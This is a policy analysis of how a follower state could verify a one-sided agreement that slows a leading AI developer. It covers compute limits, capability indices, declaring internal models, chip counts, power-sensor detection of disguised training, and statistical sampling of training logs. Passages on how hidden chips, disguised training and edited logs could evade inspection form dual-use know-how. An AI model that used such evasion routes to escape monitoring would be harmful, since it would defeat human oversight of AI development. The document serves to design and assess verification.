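g / e

If efficiency triples each year and the parties allow effective compute to double each year, physical training compute has to fall by a third each year. A limit that starts at 10²⁷ operations would be 6.7 × 10²⁶ after one year and 3.0 × 10²⁶ after three.

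Published estimates of e vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The full paper of the same name (2025) also compares individual models and finds a fivefold reduction for 12 models in one capability range. According to the paper, a careless version of this method could produce an apparent gain of 5¹² a year.

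*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain from algorithmic progress of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold by Ho and colleagues. For very small training runs, the gain may have been only 20-fold. These estimates lead to very different limits when converted to yearly rates.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Change in physical compute per year | Limit after three years, starting from 10²⁷ |
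|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold in ten years (very small runs) | 1.35 | +48% | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3,360-fold in ten years | 2.25 | −11% | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 22,000-fold in ten years | 2.7 | −26% | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Worked example | 3 | −33% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Direct comparison of models | 5 | −60% | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Trend among frontier models | 6 | −67% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

The 20-fold estimate is for runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, far too small to matter here. Even without that estimate, the limits after three years differ by a factor of almost 20.

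An error in this number changes the pace without anyone breaking a rule. If the agreement assumes a threefold gain and the true gain is sixfold, effective compute quadruples each year instead of doubling. If the agreement assumes a sixfold gain and the true gain is threefold, effective compute does not grow at all. In negotiations, the leader would have reason to argue for a low estimate and the follower for a high one.

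A steep schedule also makes hidden sites more dangerous. With a sixfold gain, the limit after three years is so low that about 12,000 chips could reach it in 90 days. A site with that many chips is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

Efficiency also improves unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. A fixed yearly reduction would therefore be too strict in most years and too loose in the year of a breakthrough.

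Anthropic provides the clearest recent example of progress speeding up without faster growth in compute. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As the news site Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and roughly guessed that using AI in research explained about 80% of the acceleration. A rule that held the growth of training compute to its earlier rate would have permitted this acceleration.

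### Limits on test scores

An output limit would cover progress from any source, including better algorithms. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 tests (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*). Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was closer to 15 points a year.

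If the agreement halves that pace, the leader may gain 7 to 7.5 points a year, or about 1.8 points a quarter, compared with about 3.6 a quarter at full speed. To catch a leader that ignored the limit after one quarter, inspectors would have to detect a difference of less than 2 points. But the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about 3.2 points on either side of its score.

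Old scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 153.99 in the edition used for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in a later one. Its score fell by 0.9 points, about half of the quarterly allowance, although the model had not changed. Globaia notes that earlier scores can move by a few points. The parties could avoid this by using one edition throughout, but then the leader could tune its models to a known set of tests, and the strongest models would eventually get nearly everything right.

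A longer measuring period helps more. If the errors in two scores are independent and each is about 3 points, the difference between the scores has an error of about 4.2 points. A leader that continued at 14 points a year would take a little over seven months to exceed its allowance by that much, which is more than half of the 12-month response window in Gan's example.

The parties would also have to fix the baseline in advance. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two calculations that Anthropic made from its own version of the index. Progress speeds up by a factor of 1.86 if the comparison starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it starts with Opus 4.6, the next major version. The speed-up also depends on which companies are included. According to Globaia, adding other companies' models to METR's analysis lowers it from 1.9 to 1.4.

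An index is therefore probably more useful for correcting a compute limit than as the limit itself. At half pace, the allowed rise over a full year is larger than the 4.2-point error, so the parties could compare the index with the agreed pace once a year and adjust the compute schedule if models had improved faster than expected.

### Why task lengths are hard to use

METR's best-known measure is easier to explain than an index score. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. But in spring 2026 the best models reached the limit of what the measure covers. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself* that this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

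If task length doubles every four months, halving the pace means it doubles every eight. Starting from 17 hours, task length could then reach 22 hours in a quarter, compared with 29 hours at full speed. The tests in use that spring could not reliably distinguish between those results.

In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The new tasks extend the scale, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models also do much worse at some kinds of work than at others. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

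Equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely increases as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The steps are more even above 30 minutes, so this problem may matter less for current models if the same holds for METR's new tasks.

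The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task lengths exaggerate what AI can do on real research inside companies. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A leader could exceed a limit on task length while its ability to do research improved much less.

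### Limits on how research happens

Process limits are the hardest to put into numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Violations would be detected through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Inspectors could identify a team working openly on a banned topic, but other cases would depend on judgement. For example, a cheaper way to serve customers may also make research cheaper.

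The share of research that AI does looks more like something inspectors could count. Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and used its model Claude to rate AI's part in each on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). In Globaia's account, the share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude's ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task gave the same score only 35% of the time. A leader could therefore lower its reported share by choosing raters who tend to give lower scores, even if every rater is honest.

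Even an accurate share would not reveal the pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity boost from AI about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It interprets Anthropic's figure as a speed-up of about 40-fold in researchers' work, and guesses that fivefold would be enough.

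Asking staff is not enough to establish how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

Developers and evaluators can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under an international agreement, this could become a dispute about whether the leader had cheated. It would be safer to treat a rise in AI's share of research as a reason for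 closer inspection than as a violation.

### Models that the company has not released

An output limit is only as reliable as the list of models that evaluators test. Anthropic had three unreleased models at the time of METR's assessment. It finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 mainly because it included newer unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

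The delay before release can hide a large advance. At 14 points a year, a model that the leader keeps to itself for six months would be 7 points ahead of its best public one, which is as much as a limit of half that pace would allow in a full year. The public score would also stop rising if the leader stopped releasing models but kept improving them.

A duty to declare internal models would remove much of this uncertainty. The leader would report each new model when training ends, along with the compute it took, its scores on agreed tests and the date staff began using it. Failing to declare a model would be a violation, whatever its score. Inspectors could compare the list with the compute register and ask about any large block of training that did not match a declared model.

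The agreement would have to define what counts as a new model, because developers save many versions during training and keep adjusting models afterwards. It could cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute and every model that staff use for AI research. Each model would also need a permanent identifier, such as a digital fingerprint of its weights, because a developer can use different names for the same model. For example, Anthropic gave METR codenames for its unreleased models that, as METR understood it, differed from the ones it used internally.

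What the leader tells evaluators does not automatically reach the follower. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster. A follower would be one of those developers, so it would probably receive scores and dates but not the reasons for the leader's progress.

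### Destroying chips instead

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler agreement in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. Inspectors can watch chips being destroyed much more easily than they can find out what working chips are doing. Greenblatt concedes that this is probably worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, under which the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary business. The two countries would still need a way to decide when AI had reached the agreed level.

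With unequal stocks, the outcome depends on whether the parties destroy equal fractions or equal numbers.

| What the parties destroy | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 |
| Half of each stock | 5 million | 500,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 500,000 chips each | 9.5 million | 500,000 | 19 to 1 |
| 900,000 chips each | 9.1 million | 100,000 | 91 to 1 |
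| Half of the leader's stock only | 5 million | 1 million | 5 to 1 |
| Three quarters of the leader's stock only | 2.5 million | 1 million | 2.5 to 1 |

If the leader and the follower destroy the same fraction of their chips, the ratio between their stocks stays the same. Destroying the same number would increase the leader's relative advantage, so the follower would have little reason to agree. If only the leader destroys chips, the follower gets closer without giving anything up.

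Destroying a share of a country's chips slows its research by a smaller share. Under Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles research speed, a country that destroyed half its chips would do research at 71% of its former speed. The leader would have to destroy three quarters of its chips to halve its speed. If only the leader did this, the follower would have 40% as many chips as the leader, well above the roughly 25% at which a mutual pause becomes unworkable at Gan's prices.

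Research might not slow at all, because the leader could destroy chips that serve customers and keep the ones its laboratories use. If its stock of chips doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the leader would also replace the destroyed half within six months unless the agreement limited new chips.

The parties also need a reliable count of each other's chips before they start. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, but critics of the idea doubt this, since two published estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by 50%. Counting errors matter more when the parties destroy a larger share of their chips. If the leader hid 5% of its chips and destroyed 90% of the rest, it would keep 1.45 million instead of the intended 1 million. The 500,000 hidden chips alone would be five times what the follower had left after destroying 90% of its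 own.

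## Checking the leader's data centres and laboratories

A hidden stock of chips would weaken a limit on training or research as much as it would weaken an agreement to destroy chips. Inspectors therefore need to locate the leader's chips before they examine what the chips are doing. The full procedure has seven steps, and some of the equipment it requires is much further along in development than the rest.

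| Step | What it establishes | What it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader declares its chips and sites | A claim that inspectors can test | A register of chips, owners and locations | Ready |
| The monitor compares the declaration with outside records | Whether the totals are plausible | Production, sales and power records, satellite images | Ready, if chipmakers and utilities cooperate |
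| Inspectors count chips | Whether the declared chips are at the declared sites | Physical access, staff and cameras | Ready, but slow |
| Inspectors classify workloads | Whether a chip's activity fits its declaration | Current sensors and network taps | Laboratory tests |
| Inspectors re-run samples of the work | Whether the logged code and data give the logged result | A secure data centre that both parties trust | Small pilots |
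| Inspectors interview staff | What the work is for, and what the records omit | Skilled interviewers and protection for whistleblowers | Ready |
| The monitor searches for undeclared sites | Whether a large site is missing from the list | Satellites, intelligence and surprise visits | Works for large sites only |

### The declaration and the records behind it

The declaration would list each site with its owner, its power supply, and the number, type and main use of its chips. It would prove nothing alone, but any omission from it would be a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten found a register of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compared.

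The parties have to decide how small a site must be for the leader to leave it out. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sets a low limit of 10²⁴ operations, so it would monitor anything faster than 16 H100s, which includes university clusters. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the parties could exempt larger sites with little risk from any single one, because a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 79 years to reach the limit. But if the exempt sites held 3% of the leader's chips in total, they could reach it together in just over three months. A cap on the total number of exempt chips would therefore limit this risk better than a cap on the size of each site.

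The monitor then compares the declaration with what the leader has bought. AI Frontiers suggests requiring the main chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, so that inspectors could subtract the declared chips from the recorded total. This is feasible because few companies are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. If the records showed deliveries of 10.3 million H100-equivalents and the leader declared 10 million, the leader would have to account for the other 300,000. Some may have failed, and others may have gone to buyers abroad.

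Satellite images provide a second comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten set the threshold for reliable detection at 10 megawatts because, in a test, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. An older estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for analysts to look at each one. That estimate is likely too low, and the number has presumably grown since. Electricity records can reveal smaller sites by their steady demand, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. The leader could also block this source, because the monitor needs utilities to cooperate.

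### Counting the chips

A matching total does not show that the chips are at the listed addresses. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with access could start checking this immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

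By a rough calculation, a small team of inspectors could count the leader's chips in less than a year. If each inspector could check 2,000 chips a day (an invented figure), 25 inspectors would need 200 working days to count all 10 million. They could save time by choosing chips at random from the register and asking to see only those.

Chips could also report their location. Each chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and its response times would show the maximum distance it could be from each server. This would spare the leader many visits and might reveal only a general location. But it requires new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. For chips already in use, visits are more dependable.

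### Identifying what the chips are doing

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, so a sensor outside the chip can sometimes distinguish them. The more common of the two methods researchers have tried is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training, inference and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites two such classifiers, which identified workloads with 97% and 98% accuracy. For one kind of disguised training not included in their labelled examples, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% for the first classifier and to 43% for the second. An extra test raised the first classifier's rate back to at least 98%.

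Kimpson tested the other method, which needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record the chip while it does permitted work, and software flags anything that looks different. A sensor clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model or trained one. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In recordings from a separate day, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

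These are strong results for a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, but frontier developers train much larger models across thousands of chips. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector. False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than a million alarms an hour across 10 million chips. The true rate is very uncertain, since Kimpson's test day included less than half an hour of permitted inference. Still, inspectors would probably need to monitor groups of chips, or a small sample of them, and investigate only repeated alarms.

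The method also depends on recordings that include every kind of permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors leave out a kind of permitted work, the detector normally raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the operator slips training into the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Poor calibration can have the same effect. With one faulty setting, Kimpson's detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with training they had arranged themselves. They would also have to repeat the recordings on several days, because a recording from one day led the software to flag 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

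An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation. Under a limit on pace, sensors would be most useful at sites the leader declares inference-only. At a site where some training is allowed, inspectors also need to know which model the operator is training and with how much compute.

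*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network gateway that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later check whether the operator's records match it. The gateway is a schematic design, and it would not show whether the declared work was allowed.

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps the training code, the data and copies of the model's weights saved during the run. Inspectors choose a segment of the run, rerun it with the same code and data from the weights saved at its start, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end. A match is good evidence that the chips did the logged work. Someone still has to read the code and decide whether the agreement permits it.

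In mid-2026, Amodo was building a pilot system for this on a single rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, so the testbed's failures may be a better guide to how ready the equipment is than Amodo's optimism.

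### How many samples are enough

Re-running everything would take about as much compute as the original work, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction p of the logged training segments breaks the rule and inspectors check n of them, the chance of missing every bad segment is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are in violation, the chance that 300 checks find none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample would contain three bad segments on average. Spread over a year, that is 0.25 findings a month, which is more than the 0.19 needed to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10% with Gan's 12-month window.

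The same violation is harder to find in a larger country because it makes up a smaller share of all the work. The table below uses the running example and assumes that the forbidden run is spread over a year, that every segment uses the same number of chip-hours, and that inspectors sample from all logged work.

| Size of forbidden run (operations) | Share of the leader's work | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Checks if the follower did it |
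|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 0.79% | about 380 | about 37 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.079% | about 3,800 | about 380 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.0079% | about 38,000 | about 3,800 |

The same formula applies to counting chips. If 50,000 of the leader's 10 million declared chips were not at their listed sites, inspectors who asked to see about 600 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This is far less work than a full count, although the inspectors would have to allow for chips under repair.

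The 95% standard is a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

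The calculation holds only for work that the leader has declared and logged truthfully. Inspectors draw the sample from the log, so a run at a hidden site has no chance of being in it, and increasing the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 would not help find it. The log also has to be final before inspectors draw the sample. If the operator could edit it afterwards, or influence which segments inspectors pick, the sample would no longer be random.

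Inspectors also have to recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise only half of the bad segments they examine, the chance of missing all of them in 300 checks rises from 5% to 22%. They could easily miss that many if the leader uses new training methods that they do not understand.

### Interviews and embedded evaluators

Staff know things that a register of chips cannot contain, such as the purpose of an experiment or the existence of an undeclared project. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claims, and both have a long history in other fields. They are harder to use in a one-sided agreement, because an American engineer who reported a violation directly to Chinese inspectors could be prosecuted at home for passing secrets to a rival. Whistleblowers would therefore need a channel to an outside body, and the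 leader's government would need to give them legal protection.

Inspectors would learn much more from interviews if they could compare the answers with internal records. AI Frontiers proposes a whole-lab inspection using records that companies already keep, including experiment logs, submitted computing jobs and, at most companies, recordings of employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether each was capability research. They could also track how much inference the company uses internally and how long its AI agents work without supervision, since both are evidence of how much research AI is doing. AI Frontiers predicts that such an inspection would make unauthorised training runs extremely hard to hide, but nobody has tried it with a foreign inspector and an uncooperative company.

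A related idea is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a laboratory while it develops a model. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes a version proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The evaluator would have the same access as an employee, including ongoing access to training, and checkpoints would apply when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. His plan remains a proposal, and American regulations do not require it.

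The main advantage of an embedded evaluator in checking a limit on pace would be timing. Inspectors who visit twice a year might learn in December about a model the company had been using since July. An evaluator in the laboratory could check the company's declaration of a new model within days. The evaluator could also notice a gain in efficiency without a change in compute, such as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

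However, Amodei designed the proposal for oversight within the United States, and his essay pairs it with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. A one-sided agreement would have to require the evaluator to report certain facts to the follower, and list those facts in advance. A short monthly statement might be enough, confirming the list of declared models and noting any change in how much research AI does. If the company could edit the statement, the follower would again depend on voluntary disclosure.

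China has no equivalent arrangement. Its regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express reports that current rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories. A Chinese inspectorate would therefore start without domestic experience of such work.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training limits become stricter and smaller sites start to matter. Public information is limited even for large sites. Epoch AI tried to catalogue the large, visible data centres and identified facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips.

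Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. If inspectors know where every new chip goes, they only have to search for hidden stock once, when the agreement begins. Secretly building a factory for advanced chips is unrealistic at present because such factories are too large and complex. The initial search matters most when the leader already has 10 million chips, because any it hides at the start may stay hidden.

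Surprise visits are the usual way to follow up a suspicion, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them. The agreement would have to set how many visits the follower may request and how quickly the leader must open the building. Inspectors do not need much time inside, because they can recognise racks of AI chips without seeing what the chips compute.

Sometimes inspectors will find chips whose use they cannot establish. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fallback, which is to switch off those chips and keep checking that they stay off. This is easy to verify but expensive for the leader, which would lose the income from the chips.

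### Three approaches to checking a claim

In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih and colleagues group verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They present the three as complementary and note that individual methods vary in maturity. The examples below show how each approach could help verify a limit on the leader's pace.

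Oversight-based verification relies on people with access. If the leader claims that none of its laboratories is working on a banned research topic, inspectors could check by reading project plans, looking at the largest computing jobs and interviewing researchers separately. They could do this today, but the finding would depend on their judgement.

Proof-based verification may be better suited to claims about a particular model. The leader might claim, for example, that its researchers use the same model that evaluators tested. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, and a secure area of the chip could confirm that the model running there has that fingerprint. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights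 or data. Dong also describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the hardware because the secure areas of existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Infrastructure-based verification restricts or measures the equipment itself. Suppose the leader claims that a data centre serves customers and cannot join a large training run. Engineers could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. At the speed assumed earlier, one group would need about 620 years to complete 10²⁷ operations. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. The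 method could become less reliable if developers learn to train models with less communication between chips.

### What existing hardware allows

The two most detailed studies seem to disagree about how much inspectors can verify with the hardware already in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, rates five types of agreement. It finds that countries could already verify agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, agreements to share chips or knowledge. It finds that governments could not verify rules about what data centres compute if they started today, but could after five years of serious effort. One method would require special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both parties have checked.

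Scher and Thiergart (2024) also conclude that most of the methods they review need years of development. But they think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building and read the logs have less need for a chip that proves what it computed.

The studies disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about access and secrecy. The Oxford report is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can train models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that inspectors may have to verify even military and intelligence uses without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement. AI Frontiers' whole-lab inspection requires even more openness, so it needs less new equipment.

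The Oxford report's assumptions are probably more realistic for a one-sided agreement, because the leader gets no inspections in return and so has less reason to open its laboratories completely. In 2026 the leader could accept a chip count, cameras and interviews without waiting for new technology. A detailed check of its training runs would require either much more access than it is likely to grant or equipment that does not exist yet.

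The equipment also has to be ready before the agreement starts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years is longer than the 18.9 months the whole agreement lasts in Gan's baseline, and far longer than the six months in the running example. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together in advance.

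### When the monitor is the weaker party

Re-running samples would take only a small share of the follower's compute, even though the follower has less than the country it inspects. Suppose each segment represents 10,000 chip-hours. The 380 checks that would probably reveal a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 3.8 million chip-hours, or about 430 chips working for a year. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the 38,000 checks would occupy about 43,000 chips for a year, which is 4.3% of the follower's stock.

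The bigger obstacle is finding a place to run the samples. The leader is unlikely to send its training code and weights to the follower's data centres. The follower's chips may be unsuitable too, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and China increasingly relies on Huawei's chips. A neutral computing site with the leader's type of chip would solve both problems. It could run the samples under joint supervision and release only whether each result matched.

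The follower would then have to trust chips that the leader's companies had designed. It could choose the chips at random from ordinary commercial shipments and take some apart, which would make tampering risky for the leader. Scher and Thiergart still call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

China may be shorter of expertise than of compute. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that some Chinese government agencies lack the technical capacity to assess advanced models. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to companies' models or logs. Responsibility for AI safety is spread across several ministries and agencies, with no central body. Beijing could recruit inspectors for sites abroad from its AI companies, but those experts would be best able to use whatever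 they learned.

The follower could not simply ask the American government for the relevant information, because the government may not have it. According to Delo, the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

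Even good experts would be inspecting work about six months ahead of their own. AI could help them search millions of log entries, and AI Frontiers suggests using either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside systems. With the first option, the follower would rely on the leader's AI to find the leader's violations. The outside systems may be weaker and miss the significance of a new method. Inspectors could reduce the risk of missed violations by hiding known violations in test data and measuring how many each system finds.

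The follower also has few independent sources on the leader's chip supply. If China is the follower, it can buy satellite images, read company accounts and collect customs statistics. But it cannot order the chip companies to open their sales records, because the main designer is American and most of the manufacturers are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. The agreement would have to require the companies to open those records, and it would have to cover the countries where they operate. Otherwise the follower would be checking the leader's declaration against figures that the leader's own companies and allies chose to provide.

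An outside inspectorate could fill many of these gaps. It could receive the sales records, run the neutral computing site and take reports from whistleblowers. National AI institutes could lend it experts, and IFP recommends that they build technical capacity for verification together. The inspectorate would also help protect the leader's secrets by making it easier to control what reaches the follower. But it would still need the leader to let inspectors in, and the follower to believe findings that its own experts could not fully check.

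The follower should therefore keep some ability to check the inspectorate's work. It could choose part of the random sample and some of the sites for surprise visits. It could also keep tracking the leader's large data centres by satellite, which requires nobody's permission. If the follower's estimate of the leader's compute came to differ widely from the inspectorate's figure, it would have specific grounds for requesting another count.

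## Protecting the leader's secrets during inspection

An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips also sees its locks, its cooling equipment and perhaps what is on staff screens. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main obstacle to arms control. A country has to let a rival inspect it to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and the rival may learn things that help it attack or catch up.

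### When openness rules out an agreement

The main model in Coe and Vaynman has one country that might secretly arm and another that monitors it, so it suits one-sided monitoring better than most. The first country decides how far to open itself to inspection. More openness raises τ, the probability that the monitor detects an attempt to arm. An agreement needs

L ≤ τ ≤ H

Inspections must detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitor would gain more by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned. If the monitor needs at least a 60% chance of detection and the leader can safely allow only 40%, no level of inspection suits both.

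L rises if cheating would work quickly or greatly shift the balance of power. H falls if the buildings that inspectors visit contain other secrets. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. That result assumes that inspections cost little, but in Gan's model the cost of monitoring eventually ends the agreement.

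The historical evidence covers Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, governments limited battleships, which spies could see being built, but not armies or aircraft, which inspectors would have had to check. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little equipment it had. Like battleships, large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can find them, but satellite images don't show what they are computing.

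Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in which openness conflicted with security account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other causes may also have contributed to the failures of arms control in these cases. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be seriously willing to make a deal.

Officials may also exaggerate what they need to hide. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military resisted inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. An AI company could have similar motives, so someone other than the company should judge which of its secrets need protection.

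### Inspecting only the leader

Under one-sided monitoring, only the leader risks exposing its secrets. In the model above, leaked information helps the monitor only if the two countries end up in a war or an arms race. But a leaked AI method would help the follower build better systems even if both countries kept the agreement, and the follower would still have it after the agreement ended.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the risk of exposing secrets among the reasons a leading state might refuse to cooperate on AI safety. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

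The United States has an advantage because inspections are less risky in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, where fewer military secrets are nearby. That advantage disappears wherever a data centre also serves the armed forces or intelligence agencies. Moving their work to separate buildings before the agreement starts would make the remaining sites easier to open to inspectors.

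### What could leak

The leader has at least four kinds of secret to protect, and no single safeguard covers all of them.

| What could leak | What the follower could do with it | Main safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the leader's model immediately | A limit on how much data can leave | Someone carries out a copy |
| Research methods | Improve its own models | Automatic checks that release only a result | Someone still has to read the code |
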